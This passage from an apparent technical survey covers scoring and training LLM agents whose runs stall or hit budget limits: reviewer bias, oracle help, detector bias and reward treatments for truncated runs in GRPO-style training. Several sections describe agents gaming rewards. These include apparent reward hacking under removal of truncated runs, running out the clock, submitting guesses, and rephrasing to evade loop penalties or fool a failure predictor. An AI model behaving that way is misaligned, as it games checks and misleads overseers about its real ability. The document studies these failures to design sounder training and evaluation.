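Gan and colleagues had people review only runs that the evaluator had rejected, so the review could raise a score but never lower it. Some accepted runs may have been wrong, so reviewers would also have to check a sample of those to estimate the success rate fairly.

Reviewing only failures can favour the system that fails more. If a reviewer wrongly marks one stalled run in ten as a success, A gains 3 successes on average and B gains 0.5, so B's lead falls from 8 points to 5.5.

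Reviewers may also be more generous to a system they expect to do well. Hiding which system produced the run reduces this risk. The review tool for WebArena-Lite showed the different settings for each task on one page, alongside the original verdicts, so reviewers could see what they were comparing. This makes corrections quicker and more consistent, but also more easily influenced by the reviewer's expectations.

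Reviewers should grade the runs in shuffled order, without seeing the system's name, and should see the automatic verdict only after they have decided. If they are grading only the work, they also shouldn't see whether a detector or a limit ended the run. An experienced reviewer may still recognise a model by its style, so two people should grade some of the runs independently, which lets the evaluator report how often they agree.

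### Assisted success and answer leakage

If an oracle rescues 18 of A's 30 stalled runs, A's assisted success rate is 68%. This measures A together with the oracle, so the evaluation should report it alongside A's unassisted rate of 50%.

The assisted score is also a poor basis for comparing A with B. If only stalled runs get help, A can be rescued in 30 runs and B in only 5. B's 37 wrong submissions get no help, so a system could raise its assisted score by stalling instead of submitting a doubtful answer. Asking for help may be the right behaviour for a product, but a comparison that allows it should fix the number of requests each system can make and let the system decide when to use them.

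Help can also leak the answer. If an oracle that has read the reference solution tells the agent which line to change and what to write there, the agent only has to copy the change, and its success is no evidence that it could have fixed the bug itself. Milder hints can leak too. In the WebArena-Lite study, one guide exposed an intermediate answer so clearly that Gan and colleagues flagged it as a possible leak, but they kept the task in their counts.

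The evaluator can limit leakage by deciding in advance what the oracle may reveal, such as the name of the failing module but no code, and by logging every message it sends. If the oracle is a stronger model, the evaluator can also have it attempt the same 18 tasks alone. If it solves 16 of them, most of the gain may come from the oracle's ability rather than from A's work before the stall. If the oracle already has the solutions, the evaluator can give its hints to a much weaker agent. If that agent also succeeds, the hints probably contain most of the answer.

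An evaluation should report the cost of help beside the assisted score. Suppose each of A's runs costs 50 cents and each call to the oracle costs $2. Helping with all 30 stalls costs $60 and gains 18 successes, which is $3.33 per added success, compared with $1 for each of A's unassisted successes.

### Detectors that favour one agent

A stall detector can distort a comparison between models even if it applies the same rule to all of them. Suppose the evaluator tuned the detector on model A's logs, and it interrupts 2% of the runs that A would have solved but 10% of those that model B would have solved. A's score falls from 50% to 49% and B's from 58% to about 52%, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to about 3. This could easily happen with the rules described earlier, since models differ greatly in how often they repeat a check or a command.

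AdaPlanBench's early stop may favour some styles of planning too. An agent that breaks three known constraints, then only two of them on the next turn, is improving, but the rule ends its run because neither plan broke a new constraint. An agent that keeps breaking new constraints can continue for up to 20 turns. The rule also depends on a model that identifies which constraints each plan breaks. The model's results exactly matched human checks on 89.8% of 166 turns, and some of its errors could trigger or prevent a stop.

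If the detector is part of the product under test, its false stops are the product's mistakes and should count against it. If the evaluator added the detector to save money, false stops are measurement errors, and the evaluator should estimate them separately for each agent. For a published comparison, the safest option is to record alarms without ending any runs. The random continuation test is a cheaper alternative.

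### What to publish

A reader needs the number of runs that ended in each way. For the two systems, the table might look like this:

| Ending | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submission | 50 | 58 |
| Wrong submission | 20 | 37 |
| Handoff | 0 | 0 |
| Stop by a detector | 18 | 2 |
| Truncation at the step limit | 12 | 3 |
| Infrastructure error after one retry | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can use these counts to calculate the score with stalls counted as failures, the score with stalls excluded, and the bounds. If reviewers changed any results, the report should give the counts before and after the changes, and the rules for making them.

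The budget should have a unit as well as a number. UK AISI explains that a token limit in Inspect can cover all tokens or only those the model writes. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, including 500 that the model writes, and the model rereads the whole history each time. A limit of 500,000 would end the run at about step 23 if it covered all tokens, but would allow 1,000 steps if it covered only written tokens.

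The harness and its version can also affect results. When METR moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. Updating a harness can also change how a run ends. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect lists a fix for certain agents that ended the whole sample when they reached their own limit. Now only the agent stops.

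The minimum to publish is therefore:

- the number of runs with each ending, for each system, including any that the evaluator excluded or retried
- the budget for each run, its unit, whether the agent could see how much remained, and the version of the harness
- the detector's rule and thresholds, the data used to set them, whether it ended runs or only recorded alarms, and its estimated false-stop rate for each system
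- the help that each system received, including who or what gave it, what information it contained, how many runs it affected, what it cost, and the score without it

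## Assigning reward to truncated runs in reinforcement learning

Counting a truncated run as a failure only lowers the score in an evaluation, but in reinforcement learning it also changes the agent, because training uses each run's reward to make the actions in that run more or less likely. The wrong treatment can teach an agent to submit guesses or to stall until it is cut off. Researchers disagree about how to treat truncated runs. Some leave them out of the update and report steadier training, while others tried this and saw training collapse.

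### Comparing runs within a group

Many current training recipes for LLM agents are variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the software judges each run only against the others in its group. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, write the advantage of run *i* in a group of *G* runs as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

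Here *r* is the reward, usually 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens the model wrote in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. On a task the agent rarely solves, a success gets a large positive advantage and each failure gets a small negative one. If every run in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

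Every token in a run gets the same advantage. If an agent finds the cause of a bug in 30 steps and then loops for 70, a negative advantage discourages the useful steps along with the loop.

### Five treatments of the same eight runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. It solves the task twice, submits a wrong result three times and runs out of budget three times. The trainer can treat the three truncated runs in five ways:

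- **Zero reward:** they count the same as wrong submissions.
- **Extra penalty:** they get a reward below zero, here −0.2.
- **Masking afterwards:** they count as zeros in the mean and standard deviation, but the software then removes their tokens from the training loss.
- **Removal beforehand:** the software leaves them out of the mean and standard deviation as well as the loss.
- **Estimated value:** each gets an estimate of what it would have earned with more steps. Here one run was nearly finished and gets 0.6, and two were looping and get 0.05 each.

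| Treatment | Each success | Each wrong submission | Each truncated run | Total for the five submitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Extra penalty | +1.70 | −0.36 | −0.77 | +2.32 |
| Masking afterwards | +1.73 | −0.58 | No update | +1.73 |
| Removal beforehand | +1.22 | −0.82 | No update | 0 |
| Estimated value | +1.55 | −0.79 | +0.62 or −0.67 | +0.73 |

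If truncated runs get zero reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73. Removing the truncated runs before computing these statistics raises the mean to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 0.49, so a success gets 1.22. The last column roughly measures how strongly the update favours submitting something over being cut off.

Giving truncated runs zero reward teaches the agent to finish within its budget, because only a submitted run can earn a reward. But a run one step away from a fix gets the same −0.58 as a run that spent 70 steps in a loop. If the limit exists only to save money during training, the agent may learn to avoid long approaches that a user would gladly pay for.

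An extra penalty discourages truncated runs more strongly than zero reward does, but it can also teach the agent to give up early. Suppose all five submissions had been wrong. With zero reward for the truncated runs, all eight rewards would be equal and there would be no update. With a reward of −0.2 for the truncated runs, each wrong submission gets an advantage of +0.77 because its reward is above the group average. The agent then learns to submit wrong answers on tasks it can't solve.

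Masking truncated runs afterwards removes the direct penalty for looping. A wrong submission still receives a penalty of 0.58 while a truncated run receives none, so continuing until truncation becomes safer for an agent that doubts its answer. But the successes still outweigh the wrong submissions, so the overall update still favours submitting.

Removing truncated runs before computing advantages makes the advantages of the submitted runs add up to zero, so the agent learns which results to submit but not that it should submit at all. Removal can also waste rare successes. If one run succeeds and the other seven run out of budget, masking the seven after computing advantages gives the success an advantage of +2.65. Removing them beforehand leaves a single reward with nothing to compare it with, so the success has no effect.

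Estimating the value of each truncated run at its cutoff can separate the nearly finished run from the two loops. Bootstrapping after a truncation does this with a value model, but GRPO doesn't train one. The trainer could instead continue each truncated run several times from the cutoff and average the results, but this takes a lot of compute. One of the failure predictors described earlier would take less. But the agent's behaviour changes during training, so the predictor would need regular recalibration, and the agent might learn to write text that the predictor rates highly.

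The length of a run also affects how strongly it is penalized. The original GRPO loss divides each run's contribution by its number of tokens, so an advantage of −0.58 spread over 100,000 tokens discourages each token a tenth as much as one spread over 10,000. Several of the recipes below divide by a constant instead, so a run ten times as long has roughly ten times the total effect. Truncated runs are usually among the longest, so "zero reward" penalizes them much more harshly in some training software than in others.

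### From overlong filtering to compact filtering

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, popularized masking truncated runs. Its overlong filtering excludes from the loss any answer that fills the maximum context length. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended this to coding agents, which can run into several kinds of limit. The report describes DeepSWE-Preview, an agent unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark in the previous section. Together AI and the Agentica team trained it from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning, with eight runs for each task. Their compact filtering masks a run if it fills the context window, reaches the maximum number of steps or spends more than 20 minutes generating.

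Together AI gives two reasons for the filter. First, an agent may produce a correct patch without knowing it. For example, it might fix the bug in its first ten steps and then patch random files until it reaches the limit. If the tests still pass, a reward of 1 reinforces every step, including the random edits, and training may collapse as such habits build up. Second, rewarding only deliberate submissions should encourage the agent to test its work until it is confident enough to submit.

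This is a good reason not to give full reward to a patch the agent never submitted, but it isn't a reason to prefer masking to zero reward, since zero reward would also avoid reinforcing the random edits.

The second reason is that the filter reduces excessive thinking within each step and encourages the agent to spread its reasoning over more steps. In a training run with the filter, responses became shorter on average and the number of steps rose. There is no matching curve for a run without the filter, so the change might have happened anyway.

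The filter was tested directly in only one comparison, on a smaller model (Qwen3-14B), where it prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. The full agent improved from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified in 200 training steps, but its training recipe included six other changes to GRPO, so the filter's share of that gain is unknown.

### Void turns

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve maths problems by writing Python code over several turns. They also mask whole runs, but they do so when any turn is "void", meaning that it contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Void turns typically contain half-written code, repetitive text or a response that stopped too soon.

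The aim is to prevent sudden, very large updates. Python interpreter output can look unlike anything in the model's original training data. The model then tends to respond with tokens to which it gave a very low probability, and these go back into its input and make the next turn stranger still. In one recorded run, the text had degenerated into nonsense by the fourth turn.

A few low-probability tokens can derail training when they appear in a run with a negative advantage. The loss multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. If an earlier update in the same batch has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the ratio is 10. The usual clipping rule limits a high ratio only when the advantage is positive, so an advantage of −0.58 enters the loss as −5.8.

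The second problem is credit assignment. A run that reasons well for two turns and fails in the third gets the same negative advantage on every turn. Xue and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to avoid multi-turn work, because a single turn is safer.

Several versions were compared on a 7-billion-parameter model. Training was unstable for the weaker versions, so their scores are the best that each reached within 1,000 updates.

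| Version | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask runs that contain a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| Stop at the void turn but keep the run in the loss | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Mask only the tokens with the highest probability ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Mask only the least likely tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| No filtering | 20.8 | 73.1 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of masking better than any other comparison in this section. Both versions deal with void turns, but the one that lets failed runs affect the model scores about half as high as the other on the AIME maths competition.

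However, this result provides little evidence about ordinary stalls. A coding agent that keeps rerunning the same test is probably generating tokens to which it assigns very high probability, so the argument about exploding updates wouldn't apply. Xue and colleagues caution that void turns may not be a useful sign outside this kind of task, and they allowed at most ten turns per run.

### Masking combined with penalties

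Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, use "void" differently, for a run that produces no valid answer only because it reaches the token or turn limit. They trained agents to answer questions by searching the web, with up to eight turns per run, and about 10% to 15% of runs were void. They gave void runs a reward of −0.2, included that reward in the group's mean and standard deviation, and then masked the runs from the loss.

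This combines the second and third treatments in the list above. In the group of eight, a success would get +1.70, a wrong submission −0.36 and a truncated run no update. The truncated runs would still influence the agent by making the submitted runs look better in comparison. In a group with five completely wrong answers and three truncated runs, only the wrong answers would produce an update, each with an advantage of +0.77. That could be harmful here, because the researchers' main complaint about such agents is that they answer before searching enough.

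The same recipe treats malformed tool calls much more strictly. At first, the software returned the error message and let the agent try again. This worked fairly well for an 8-billion-parameter model, but a 4-billion-parameter model often collapsed into producing many malformed calls after about 40 training steps. The software now ends a run at the first malformed call and gives the run a reward of −0.2 without masking it. The agent is clearly responsible for a malformed call, but it might have been doing useful work when a run reached the limit.

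Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-o3*, trained an agent that searches long videos by cropping out short clips. They adopted over-turn masking from the earlier system Mini-o3, which keeps the agent from being penalised for reaching the turn limit. They also reduce the bonus for a correct answer if the agent needed more tool calls than a reference number:

$$\gamma = 1 - \lambda\,(k - k_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{if } k > k_{\text{ref}}, \text{ otherwise } 1$$

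Here *k* is the number of calls, *k*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference number for that question, and *λ* sets how fast the bonus shrinks. With *λ* = 0.1, an agent that makes three more calls than *k*<sub>ref</sub> keeps 70% of its bonus. The factor applies only to correct answers, so it teaches the agent to stop sooner on questions it can answer. It doesn't discourage a run that searches until the limit and never answers, because that run earns no bonus and the mask removes the run from the update.

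### The collapse in SWE-Master

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried DeepSWE-style masking on a coding agent in *SWE-Master* and got the opposite result. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate successful runs by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with four runs per task and a limit of 150 turns. When they masked truncated runs and gave them zero reward, the average reward fell steadily until training collapsed.

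Early in training, about 20% of runs hit a limit, often because the agent kept writing and changing tests without ever submitting. When the researchers graded the unsubmitted patches, about 24.3% solved the task, so roughly one run in twenty had succeeded without getting credit. The agents seemed to lack confidence in their work, or had written tests so strict that a correct fix couldn't pass them.

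The remedy was to submit the patch automatically when the run reached a limit and to halve its reward:

| How the run ended | Reward if the patch works | Reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted | 1 | 0 |
| Time, step or token limit | 0.5 | 0 |
| The container failed to start | Excluded from training | Excluded from training |

Song and colleagues compute the advantage as the run's reward minus the average reward of the other three runs, without dividing by the standard deviation. The half reward therefore has different effects on easy and hard tasks. A run cut off with a working patch gets an advantage of +0.5 if the other three all failed, so the agent learns from the fix, but −0.5 if the other three all submitted correct patches, so the agent learns that it should have submitted.

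With this design, reward and run length both rose steadily. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified increased from 57.8% after fine-tuning to 61.4%. In the final evaluation, its average run took about 111 turns, up from about 94, and many runs ended after 120 to 140 turns. The environment reported how many steps remained after every turn, which probably helped the agent work close to the limit and still submit in time.

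The comparison doesn't show that masking caused the collapse, because the two versions differ in both the mask and the reward for working patches. Earlier in the paper, Song and colleagues blame the collapse on zero reward for truncated runs and don't mention masking. A cleaner experiment would test all four combinations of mask or no mask and half reward or zero reward. If the version with zero reward and no mask trained well, masking would be the likely cause.

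### Masking in reasoning without tools

He et al. ran a cleaner experiment with Skywork-OR1, a family of models that solve maths and programming problems in one long answer without tools. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using 16 answers per problem, each limited to 8,000 tokens, and varied only the treatment of truncated answers. At the start of their main training run with this limit, about 40% of answers were truncated.

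| Treatment | Truncation rate | Accuracy of completed answers | Overall training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward, no mask | Fell | Dropped sharply at first | Rose |
| Masking afterwards | Between the other two | Dropped sharply at first | Rose |
| Removal beforehand | Rose | Rose | Fell |

Removing truncated runs beforehand made the model's completed answers more accurate, as intended, but the model completed fewer of them and its overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues describe this as apparent reward hacking, meaning that the model improved the measured quantity without getting better at the real task. The eight-run example suggests how this happens. With truncated runs removed, training penalizes wrong answers but not truncation, and it does nothing to encourage the model to finish.

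The researchers then tested all three versions with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which leaves room for nearly every answer. All three had the same accuracy on AIME 2024, so masking had brought no lasting benefit. The clear advantage of zero reward was that it taught the model to be brief. In the main run, the first stage of training cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with comparable accuracy at the 32,000-token limit. When the researchers later raised the training limit, both length and accuracy increased again, so the model could still use longer answers well.

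This last finding may not hold for agents. A model can often shorten a long chain of reasoning by leaving out repetition and needless checks, but an agent that has to read ten files and run a slow test suite can't shorten its work that way. Penalizing it for reaching the limit might teach it to skip reading the files.

### Why the results differ

| | Starting model | Truncated early in training | Reported effect of masking |
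|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | General reasoning model, no example runs | Not given | Prevented or delayed collapse in a 14-billion-parameter model |
| SWE-Master | Fine-tuned on successful coding runs | About 20% | Falling reward, then collapse |
| Skywork-OR1 | Fine-tuned on long reasoning | About 40% | No gain at a larger limit |
| SynPlanResearch-R1 | Fine-tuned on research runs | 10–15% | Part of a successful recipe |

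Song and colleagues attribute the conflict with DeepSWE to differences in the starting model and task difficulty. Their agent had already learned from long example runs and trained on a varied set of problems, while DeepSWE-Preview started without examples and trained on a simpler set.

The starting model can't be the whole explanation. SynPlanResearch-R1 reports no collapse, although its agents had also learned from example runs and its recipe masks truncated runs. Together AI found that reinforcement learning brought no improvement after 100 iterations when it started from four models fine-tuned on runs by Claude. This fits the idea that fine-tuned models need a different recipe, but Together AI reports a lack of progress, not a collapse, and doesn't link it to the filter.

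Masking could do more harm on harder tasks, because they produce more truncated runs, so the mask removes more of each batch, and fewer successes, so each lost success matters more. Smaller groups add to this. If a quarter of the runs on a task hit the limit, a group of eight has six runs left on average, and a group of four has three. Together AI also tried two other sets of coding tasks and saw little improvement, often because none of the runs on a task succeeded, which is a problem for any version of GRPO, with or without a mask.

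Masking seemed to do no harm when 10% to 15% of runs were truncated, but did harm at 20% and 40%. These figures come from a web research agent, a coding agent and a maths model with different rewards, so they can't establish a safe level.

A better explanation is probably what the agent was doing when the limit stopped it. If it was making random edits after an accidental fix, as in Together AI's example, rewarding the run would reinforce bad habits, so leaving it out is reasonable. If it had solved the task but not submitted its solution, as in many of the SWE-Master runs, leaving it out discards a success and doesn't teach the agent to submit. If its output had turned into nonsense, as in SimpleTIR, even a deserved penalty could destabilise the model.

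One plausible explanation for the SWE-Master collapse is that the mask left the agent's testing loops unpenalized until they dominated its behavior. If so, its runs should have grown longer, just as the share of truncated runs grew in the Skywork experiment with removal. But Song and colleagues present growing run length as a benefit of their own design, which suggests that the masked runs did not grow in the same way, so the cause remains uncertain.

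### Penalties aimed at loops

A trainer can also penalise the loop itself, whether or not the run reaches a limit. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, did this for an agent that answers questions about images by searching the web for up to 75 turns. Another model scores the final answer from 0 to 1, and the software subtracts 0.10 for each of these behaviours:

- stopping after fewer than three tool calls without a correct answer
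- using up the token limit for a turn without calling a tool or answering correctly
- repeating stock phrases that suggest stalled reasoning in an unsuccessful run
- repeating a search, even in a run that ends with a correct answer.

The search rule catches exact repeats and queries that share most of their words. It measures shared wording with Jaccard overlap, the number of words two queries share divided by the total number of distinct words across the two. Like the word-overlap checks described earlier, this rule misses many rephrased searches, so an agent could learn to avoid the penalty by changing its wording instead of its approach.

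These penalties have a more basic gap. After all the adjustments, the software raises any negative reward to zero. A run with a completely wrong answer already scores zero, so it loses nothing by looping as well:

| Run | Score for the answer | Penalties | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but repeated a search | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Partly correct, with a repeated search and stock phrases | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
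| Wrong after a sensible search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong after looping to the limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The penalties therefore discourage loops in runs that achieved something, but failed runs get the same reward whether or not they looped. Tai and colleagues set the floor at zero so that no valid run would score below runs that call several tools at once, which get exactly zero. Lowering both the floor and the reward for that violation to, say, −0.5 would keep this order and let the loop penalties affect failed runs.

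A negative reward would bring back the risk that the agent learns to prefer quick wrong answers to long searches. The penalty for stopping after fewer than three tool calls is meant to prevent this, but it too would need a lower reward floor to work on completely wrong answers.

The effect of a penalty also depends on how the software computes the advantage. Suppose seven of eight runs score 0 and one looping run scores −0.1. GRPO divides the looping run's small difference from the group mean by the group's small standard deviation. The resulting advantage is −2.65, as large as the positive advantage a lone success would get among seven failures. Tai and colleagues subtract the average of the other runs and don't divide, so the same run would get −0.1. Small penalties added to GRPO will therefore dominate the training signal from groups in which every run failed, unless the division is dropped.

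Tai and colleagues used this reward throughout their recipe, and their results don't show how much the penalties contributed. At every training step they plotted, the agent's failed runs averaged more tool calls than its successful runs.

### Raising the limit in stages

Instead of changing the reward, the trainer can start with a low limit on run length and raise it as the agent improves. A weak agent tends to go wrong early, so a higher limit mostly adds failed steps. In experiments by He et al., a model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then 16,000 reached the same accuracy as one trained with 16,000 from the start, and saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 updates.

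Tai and colleagues allowed 25 turns for the first 5 training steps, 50 turns for the next 10 and 75 turns after that. Collecting the runs took about 15 minutes per training step in the first stage and 25 minutes later on. An agent that had 75 turns from the start did no better in early tests than one with 25, and its score later declined. The decline is weak evidence against long limits, because guidance from a teacher model may have caused it. The agent with 25 turns also declined when it received this guidance for longer than in the main recipe.

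A low limit truncates more runs, so the treatment of truncated runs matters most in the first stage. Giving them zero reward worked well in that stage for Skywork-OR1. If the first stage allows 25 turns, it should contain only tasks that can be finished in that many, because the agent will get no successes to learn from on longer tasks.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

Before choosing how to treat truncated runs, a developer can check what the limit is cutting off. For example, they can collect 100 truncated runs from the starting model, grade the work each left behind, and let each continue with twice the budget. Suppose 24 had already solved the task at the cutoff, 16 more succeed with the extra steps, and 60 still fail. Giving all 100 zero reward would then be wrong for 40 of them, and masking them all would discard the training signal from 24 finished solutions and from many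 loops that should be discouraged.

| What the check finds | Reasonable treatment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The task was already solved | Grade the work and give reduced reward | Too high a reward teaches the agent never to submit |
| The agent was making progress | Raise the limit, or estimate the run's value | The estimate may be poor |
| The agent was looping | Zero reward, perhaps with a loop penalty | The agent may learn to submit guesses |
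| The output had become incoherent | Mask the run | The agent isn't taught to avoid the failure |
| The infrastructure failed | Remove the run before computing the group's statistics | Crashes that the agent caused go unpunished |

No published experiment has compared this mixture with a single rule for all truncated runs. The mixture also depends on sorting runs correctly during training. Tests can identify finished work and fixed rules can catch exact loops, but recognising useful progress is harder. When a run can't be classified, zero reward with a visible step counter is a sensible default if the limit is part of the task. If the limit only saves money, masking the run afterwards is easier to defend, provided someone monitors the truncation rate.

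### What to monitor

The average reward can rise while the agent gets worse at the task, and it can fall while its completed work improves. He and colleagues show why by splitting the overall accuracy into two factors. If truncated runs score zero,

$$\text{overall accuracy} = (1 - \text{truncation rate}) \times \text{accuracy of completed runs}$$

Three invented readings from a training run show how to use this:

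| | Truncation rate | Accuracy of completed runs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| The agent learns to finish | 10% | 42% | 38% |
| The agent learns to run out the clock | 55% | 60% | 27% |

In the second row, the falling accuracy of completed runs can be harmless, because the agent now also completes the harder tasks on which it used to run out of budget. In the main Skywork run, this accuracy fell for the first 100 updates and then began to recover. If it keeps falling while runs get shorter, the agent is probably learning to guess. The third row looks like progress to anyone who plots only the accuracy of completed runs, so a trainer who masks truncated runs also needs to plot the truncation rate.

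Run length is easier to interpret if the trainer plots it separately for successes, wrong submissions and truncated runs. A drop in the length of runs with wrong submissions suggests that the agent is giving up. If successful runs get longer, the agent may be solving harder tasks or checking its work more than it needs to. The share of truncated runs that already contain a working solution helps to distinguish these two explanations. If this share rises, the agent is failing to submit finished work.

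With any form of masking, the trainer should also track how much of each batch remains. If 40% of runs are masked, each update uses only 60% of the runs generated. He et al. suggest that this smaller effective batch may be one reason removing truncated runs beforehand brought no improvement.

Penalties and bonuses can hide a plateau, so the unadjusted success rate is worth plotting separately. Tai and colleagues track it alongside the model's entropy. If entropy drops sharply while the success rate stays flat over several checks, they take this as a sign that the agent has settled into a narrow set of behaviors. They then return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training with a lower learning rate and a stronger incentive to explore.

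Finally, it helps to test the agent occasionally with a much larger step budget than it has in training, because two agents with the same score at 50 steps may differ a lot at 150. If the score at the larger budget holds steady while training runs get shorter, the agent has become more efficient. If that score falls, the agent is learning from the training limit to abandon work it could have finished.

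## Training agents on stalled runs and on when to ask for help

A reward of zero discourages a stalled run but doesn't show the agent what to do instead. If every attempt at a task stalls, a method such as GRPO gets no training signal from those attempts. A developer can make a stalled run more useful for training by having an expert model continue it, giving the agent a hint and letting it try again, or removing the wasted steps from the training data. An agent can also learn to ask for help, but this requires a carefully chosen reward because it is easy to teach an agent to give up on tasks it could have solved.

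### Letting an expert take over

A small model is usually taught from a larger one by fine-tuning it on the larger model's successful runs. These runs contain few of the mistakes that the small model makes, so it rarely sees how to recover from them. After one mistake, it is in a situation unlike its training data and is more likely to make another, a problem called covariate shift. DAgger (2011) addresses this by letting the learner act and recording what an expert would do in each situation the learner reaches. *LLM4Cov* (2026), a paper on agents that write test programs, cites research that found the same weakness in web agents trained only on expert runs.

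Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, adapted the idea to coding agents:

1. The small model, called the student, starts fixing a bug.
2. At a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30, the harness replaces it with an expert model. The expert receives the student's history, rewritten in its own format, with no sign that another model produced it.
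3. The expert finishes the task, and unit tests grade the result.
4. The researchers keep only successful runs and train the student on the expert's turns. They mask the student's own turns.

In one run, the student searched for the bug for 29 turns without finding it. The expert then found it, wrote and tested a patch, and submitted it. Unlike DAgger, which asks the expert for a single action at a time, this method produces a finished run, so tests can check the expert's work.

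On SWE-bench Verified, the method gave a relative improvement over training on complete expert runs of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter student. The larger student solved 40.0% of tasks. A similar model trained on complete expert runs solved 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%. Differences in test setup can therefore be as large as the gain.

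The expert takes over whether or not the student has stalled, so many takeovers happen while the student is doing fine. None happens after turn 30, so the data contain no rescue from a stall that begins later. The researchers also discard any run with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands, because training on such runs made the student much worse. If the filter covers the student's part of the run, it also removes cases in which the expert broke a loop, which are the most useful examples for teaching recovery. Someone who wants those examples could apply the filter only to the expert's turns and use a stall detector to choose some of the takeover points, though the researchers tested neither change.

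### Hints and second attempts

The agent can also make the second attempt itself, with a hint. In *Agent-RLVR*, Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent attempt 817 coding tasks several times each. When an attempt failed, a teacher model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) wrote a hint, and the agent tried again. The hint could be a plan, an explanation of the error in the last attempt, or the file and location to edit.

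The researchers paired each guided attempt that passed the tests with a failed attempt at the same task made without a hint. They also formed pairs from unguided attempts alone. They then trained the agent on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better run in each pair relative to the worse one. The paper's algorithm stores each pair with only the original task description, so the agent learns to produce the better run without seeing the hint.

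The agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, improved from 9.4% to 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, with no hints during the test. Without guided runs in its training data it reached 19.8%, so the hints account for 2.6 of the 13 points. This difference is smaller than the reported standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so it is weak evidence on its own. The share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose, from 34.2% to 38.4%. Some of the training runs came from the teacher, so the overall gain isn't purely from the agent's own practice. The agent also followed a simple fixed procedure of finding the code and then repairing it, which gave it little opportunity to loop for dozens of steps.

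A very specific hint can teach an agent to guess instead of search. Suppose the hint names the file with the date bug, and the agent immediately opens that file and fixes the bug. Training on this run with the hint removed rewards the agent for opening the right file without looking for it. A hint such as "trace where the date string is parsed" leaves the search to the agent. Da and colleagues found a related problem with ordinary fine-tuning, which worked better without the guided runs. They suspect that the model had overfitted to the prompt that contained the hints.

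### Crediting the agent only for its own work

If an expert supplies some of the actions in a run and reinforcement learning treats them as the agent's own, the update is wrong in two ways. The expert's actions may have been very unlikely under the agent's policy, so the usual estimate of how to improve that policy is no longer valid. The agent's earlier steps also get credit for the expert's success.

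Suppose an agent gets stuck in all eight of its attempts at a task, and an expert then finishes three of them. If the rescued runs get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, GRPO gives the three an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77. Training then reinforces what the agent did while stuck in the three rescued runs, even though it behaved equally badly in all eight.

Imitation learning can use the expert's actions because it treats them as examples to copy, not as choices that the agent made. The appropriate treatment therefore depends on the method:

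| Part of the run | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's steps before the help | Mask | Reward only if asking was justified, or mask |
| A hint or a tool's reply | Mask | Mask |
| The expert's actions | Train on them if the run succeeded | Mask |
| The agent's steps after the help | Train on them if they don't depend on a leaked answer | Judge by the final result |

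Masking the hint removes its words from the loss, but the agent can still read them. The agent's later steps may be good only because of what the hint revealed, so it still needs to be tested without hints.

### Teaching small models to stagnate less

Cao and colleagues' stagnation score, introduced earlier, rates each turn by how closely it resembles previous ones. Their training method, progress-aware distillation, uses the score to correct small models that have learned from a larger one. They found that small models stagnated even on tasks from the models' own training data, so training them further to copy the larger model was unlikely to solve the problem.

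The student first learns from successful runs by GPT-4.1. It then attempts the same tasks, and training compares its run *τ̃* with the teacher's run *τ*:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\tau|}\log p(\tau) - \frac{\beta}{|\tilde\tau|}\log p(\tilde\tau) - f\right) - \lambda\log p(\tau)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the student assigns to a run's reasoning and actions, excluding tool replies, and |*τ*| is the run's length in tokens. The function *σ* turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and *β* and *λ* are constants. The first part of the loss pushes the student towards the teacher's run and away from its own. The last part keeps the teacher's run likely, because otherwise both probabilities could fall.

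The margin *f* determines how far apart the two runs should be:

$$f = c_0\left[\alpha\max(0,\Delta S) + (1-\alpha)\,w\right]$$

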